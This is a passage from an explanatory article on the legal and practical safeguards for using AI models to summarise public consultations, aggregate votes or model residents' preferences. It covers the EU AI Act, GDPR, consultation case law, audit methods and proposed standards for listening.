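A common problem with language models is that a rerun gives a different answer. The company that hosts the model may have updated or withdrawn it, and even the same version can respond differently to the same prompt. If an official summarises a consultation again and one theme has disappeared, the cause could be an update, chance or tampering, and the two summaries alone won't show which. The official could run the prompt 20 times and publish how often each theme appears. If a theme appears in only 11 of the 20 summaries, whoever chooses a single summary to give the council decides whether it reads about that theme.

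An AI system has to optimise for something, as Noema points out, and the person who writes the prompt often chooses what. Asking for the proposal that most residents want may produce a different answer from asking for the one that the fewest would object to. Councillors who see only the answer can't tell which of these the operator asked for.

### Does the EU AI Act cover a learned aggregator?

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. Point 8(b) of its Annex III covers systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. It excludes systems whose output people are not directly exposed to, such as software for planning a campaign's logistics.

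The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III*, published in May 2026, set two conditions for a system to fall under point 8(b). Its intended purpose must be to influence an election, a referendum or people's voting behaviour, and people must be directly exposed to its output. The intended purpose is whatever the provider, usually the developer, specifies. It doesn't matter whether the system succeeds or who uses it.

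The provision covers an assistant that compares a voter's opinions with the parties' positions and recommends the closest match, so it would also cover a personal proxy that recommends a party or candidate. The draft's example doesn't mention referendums, but the provision does, so it probably also covers advice on how to vote in one.

Most tools that draft group statements or sort consultation responses fall outside point 8(b), because a consultation is neither an election nor a referendum. Participatory budgeting is less clear. The draft includes local referendums but doesn't define "referendum", so a binding vote on which playground to fund may or may not count.

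A neural network that replaced the voting rule in a public election would be the hardest case, and the draft does not address it. The draft excludes software that only scans and tallies ballots, because its purpose isn't to influence the result, but a network that applies a learned rule does more than tally. Under the draft, "influencing the outcome" also includes redrawing constituency boundaries, which, like the choice of a voting rule, can change who wins without changing anybody's vote. This is a good argument for covering such a network, but the wording doesn't settle the question. A provider could describe the network's purpose as finding the winner, and it is debatable whether voters are directly exposed to an output that they see only after voting.

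Whether a rule is learned or fixed could also affect whether the Act applies. According to the draft, a voter advice questionnaire with fixed scoring may not be an AI system. By the same reasoning, the Act would not cover an ordinary program that adds up Borda points, but it could cover a neural network that imitates that program.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), a companion document, states that the guidance isn't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. In September 2026, the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) reported that the Commission would adopt a final version by the end of the year. The organisation had worried that requiring intent would exclude almost every system, but it found the draft broader than expected. It still wants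 a clearer rule for general chatbots. The draft excludes a chatbot that refuses to give voting advice, which suggests that one without this safeguard could be covered.

Article 6(3), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, exempts some systems on the list from the extra duties when they don't materially influence decisions, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates their personal characteristics. A proxy model that predicts its user's political choices profiles that user, so the exemption doesn't cover it.

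The European Union amended the Act in 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A city that introduced a system in November 2027 could have almost three years to comply. The duties would help with recounts because they include technical documentation, human oversight and automatic logs of what the system did.

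A different part of the Act already applies to some group statements. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 has required organisations to disclose when text they publish to inform people about matters of public interest is AI-generated. Mondaq's *The EU’s New AI Transparency Rules* describes exceptions for human review and editorial responsibility. A council that publishes an AI-generated consensus statement as the residents' view would probably have to label it, unless an official has reviewed it and the council takes editorial responsibility.

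This duty falls on the deployer, meaning whoever is responsible for deciding to use the system and for how it is used. According to Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026), the Commission's November 2026 guidelines say that a company that hires an advertising agency is not a deployer if it doesn't decide whether and how the agency uses AI. A council might therefore avoid the duty if it hires a consultant to summarise comments and doesn't ask about the method, but it would not if it chose the model and wrote the prompt. The contract should name the responsible party, because otherwise the council and the consultant may each say the other is responsible.

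### Privacy law and the right to contest

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

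Article 22 probably doesn't cover the choice of a library site, since that decision is about the town, not any particular resident. It would be more relevant if a city used proxy models of its residents to rank families for social housing, as the Pittsburgh charity ranked food recipients. Each family could argue that the ranking was a decision about them.

The city's ranking could count as an automated decision even if a housing officer makes the final choice. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply if the officer almost always follows the ranking. But the ruling was about credit, and no court appears to have extended it to a model that combines many people's preferences.

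Proxy models also raise a problem under Article 9, which restricts the use of data revealing political opinions. In 2022 the court ruled that sensitive data include information from which someone can infer a sensitive trait. A prediction of how a named person would vote very likely counts as sensitive data. An organisation would normally need that person's explicit consent to make the prediction, even if it never used it to cast a vote.

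The European Commission has proposed changing Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that a draft compromise among the member states appeared to drop the change. The UK has already replaced its own version of the article with more permissive rules, through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

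The Council of Europe's AI convention deals more directly with democracy. The Council, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the treaty for signature in September 2024. Article 5 requires countries to take measures against the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions and processes. They must also seek to protect people's ability to take part in public debate and form opinions freely. Article 14 requires countries to provide remedies, including enough information for affected people to contest decisions that AI made or substantially informed.

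These obligations would help a resident challenge a network's choice of library site. But the convention binds only countries that ratify it, and each country decides how to carry it out. It doesn't specify what an operator must archive or how a recount should work, and it has no court of its own to hear the resident's complaint.

### The duty to consider what people wrote

When governments use learned aggregators to read public comments, the most relevant law often predates AI. In the United States, section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act requires federal agencies to consider the relevant material the public submits on most proposed regulations and to explain the final rule's basis and purpose. Courts also require agencies to respond to significant comments. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court put an air pollution plan on hold, partly because the agency had probably not adequately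 answered a concern raised by commenters.

A comment's significance depends on its content, not on how many people repeat it. Suppose an agency receives 9,999 copies of a form letter about a dam and one comment containing evidence that the dam's foundations are unsafe. A summary that ranks themes by frequency could omit the only comment the agency is legally required to answer.

An agency's most senior officials don't have to read every comment themselves. Schneier on Security's *AI Could Shore Up Democracy* (2023) notes that staff have read and summarised comments for over half a century, and that in 2021 a council of federal data officers recommended software for removing duplicates and grouping similar comments. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), a case about official hearings, the Supreme Court allowed subordinates to sift the evidence as long as the person making the decision considers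 it. No court appears to have decided whether a language model can take the subordinates' place. An agency that relied on one would face less legal risk if people also searched for unusual comments.

In the UK, courts judge public consultations by the Gunning principles, named after a 1985 case. A public body must consult while its plans can still change, give enough information for a proper response, allow enough time, and conscientiously consider the responses. Not every decision requires consultation, but a body that chooses to consult must do it fairly.

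These principles also limit an operator's control over which options people are told about. In *Moseley v Haringey* (2014), the Supreme Court found a consultation on council tax support unfair because the council had told residents about its preferred scheme without explaining that there were alternatives. The council would have been just as responsible for the omission if a model had drafted the consultation document.

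In another British case, a 2005 dispute over a ban on the herb kava, the Court of Appeal held that a minister need not read every document but must know enough to take every legally relevant point into account. If a tool like Consult missed the few responses that described a rare but legally relevant injury, the minister's decision could be open to challenge.

English councils would also have difficulty handing a binding decision to a network. The Local Government Act 1972 lets them delegate their functions to committees, officers and other authorities, but it doesn't mention software. An officer can use a model for advice, but a policy of always adopting its output would invite a challenge that the officer hadn't exercised judgement.

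None of these rules sets an acceptable error rate for summaries or requires a council to keep the model it used. Private groups have even more freedom, since a club or an online organisation mostly follows its own constitution and the general law of contracts and associations. Members who want a right to a recount should put it in the constitution before they adopt a learned aggregator.

### Matching safeguards to failures

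Each safeguard works only against particular failures. For example, publishing a network's code would not reveal the four networks that the library operator deleted, and fixing the network in advance would not reveal that it treats sites differently because of their labels. The table matches common failures to safeguards.

| Failure | Safeguard | How far anyone has tried it |
|---|---|---|
| People can't tell what the system aims for | Publish the rule and the objective | In use: X publishes the code for Community Notes |
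| The operator picks or swaps a model to get a result | Fix the model before the vote and archive it | Mostly a proposal for collective decisions |
| The order of voters or the names of options change the winner | Reorder the voters, rename the options and run the model again | Tested in research on voting networks |
| Predictions are worse for some groups | Publish error rates by group | Measured in research, as in Brazil |
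| A summary misrepresents comments | Link each claim to the original comments | Partly in use: readers can check Bowling Green's summaries against ideas and votes |
| A consensus text hides a minority | Record dissent alongside it | Tested in research through slates of statements |
| A bad output becomes the decision | Let people reject it | In use: Los Angeles residents voted on the options, and Pittsburgh dispatchers chose the charity |
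| The mistake comes to light after the decision | Allow people to contest and reverse it | Available through courts and complaints procedures, but dedicated appeals are mostly a proposal |

Error rates are hard to measure for small groups, which may need them most. If a proxy model is right for 80% of 400 sampled residents, its true accuracy is probably within 4 percentage points of that figure. With only 25 people from a small minority, the margin is about 16 points, so an audit could miss that the model is much less accurate for them. Collecting more data would help, but it could require the organisation to record people's ethnicity, health or politics.

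Links from a summary to the original comments let readers check that its claims have support, but they don't lead readers to comments that the summary left out. Mahajan's *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI mediated public consultation* describes a method that starts from the comments instead. It measures how closely the sentences in a summary match each submission in meaning, then looks for clusters of submissions with poor matches.

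Mahajan measured how well official summaries covered submissions on two topics in Canada's 2025 consultation on its AI strategy, using 5,253 records from 2,861 participants. On average, the summaries covered the submissions better than random text of the same length did. Coverage tended to be weakest for submissions expressing particular views, especially criticism of educational technology and distrust of technology and its oversight. An official who checked only the average could have missed this pattern.

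However, the statistical significance of the summaries' advantage over random text depended on which model Mahajan used to compare meanings. Auditors should therefore disclose which model they use. A close match also doesn't prove that a summary is correct. "Residents want the school to use tablets" and "residents don't want the school to use tablets" can match closely because they are about the same subject. The method is most useful for finding neglected comments that a person should then read.

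Human approval is the most common safeguard, but officials may stop checking if the model is usually right. An organisation could test for this by mixing in 20 recommendations it knows are wrong. If officials catch only six, their review probably misses most errors of that kind. The organisation would have to remove the planted errors before they affected anyone.

### Five standards for listening

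In Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem*, Beth Simone Noveck proposes five standards for governments that use AI to process what people tell them. She worries that every summary determines which views an institution will notice and which will disappear. Suppose the library council receives 600 comments, and a model summarises them as support for the Centre site because of its bus links. The council could apply the standards like this:

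- **Fidelity to what people said.** An official reads 60 randomly chosen comments and checks whether they support the summary.
- **Plurality and disagreement.** Forty people wrote that the hill at the Centre site would be difficult for wheelchair users. The summary keeps their objection even though it appears in only 7% of the comments.
- **Traceability.** Readers can open the comments behind the claim about bus links.
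- **Contestability.** A resident finds that the model has counted her complaint about the buses as support for the site, and has it corrected before the council votes.
- **A connection to decisions.** The council publishes what it will do about the hill, or why it will do nothing.

The last standard applies even when the summary is perfect. Noveck warns that consultations with no effect on what governments do can make people cynical. But the list is meant for listening, not for voting, and an operator could still produce ten summaries that all meet the first four standards and give the council the one most favourable to Centre. So the council would also need to fix the prompt and the number of runs in advance.

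*Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) observed that ministers had promoted AI summaries of consultations more than researchers had, and that few results were available. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers public institutions' staffing, procurement rules, audit capacity and legal frameworks deeply inadequate for using such tools well. A small council may have nobody who can inspect a model, and would then depend on the company that sold it. The council can at least insist on a contract that gives an independent auditor access to the model, the prompts and the logs.

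Appeals can be simple. EU rules on settling consumer disputes out of court offer a precedent, because 2025 amendments require the parties to be told about automated decision-making and let them ask for a human to review the outcome. A council could adopt a similar rule and wait 30 days before signing a building contract, since an appeal is much less useful after construction starts. If a resident showed during that time that the network had broken a tie, the councillors could vote again.
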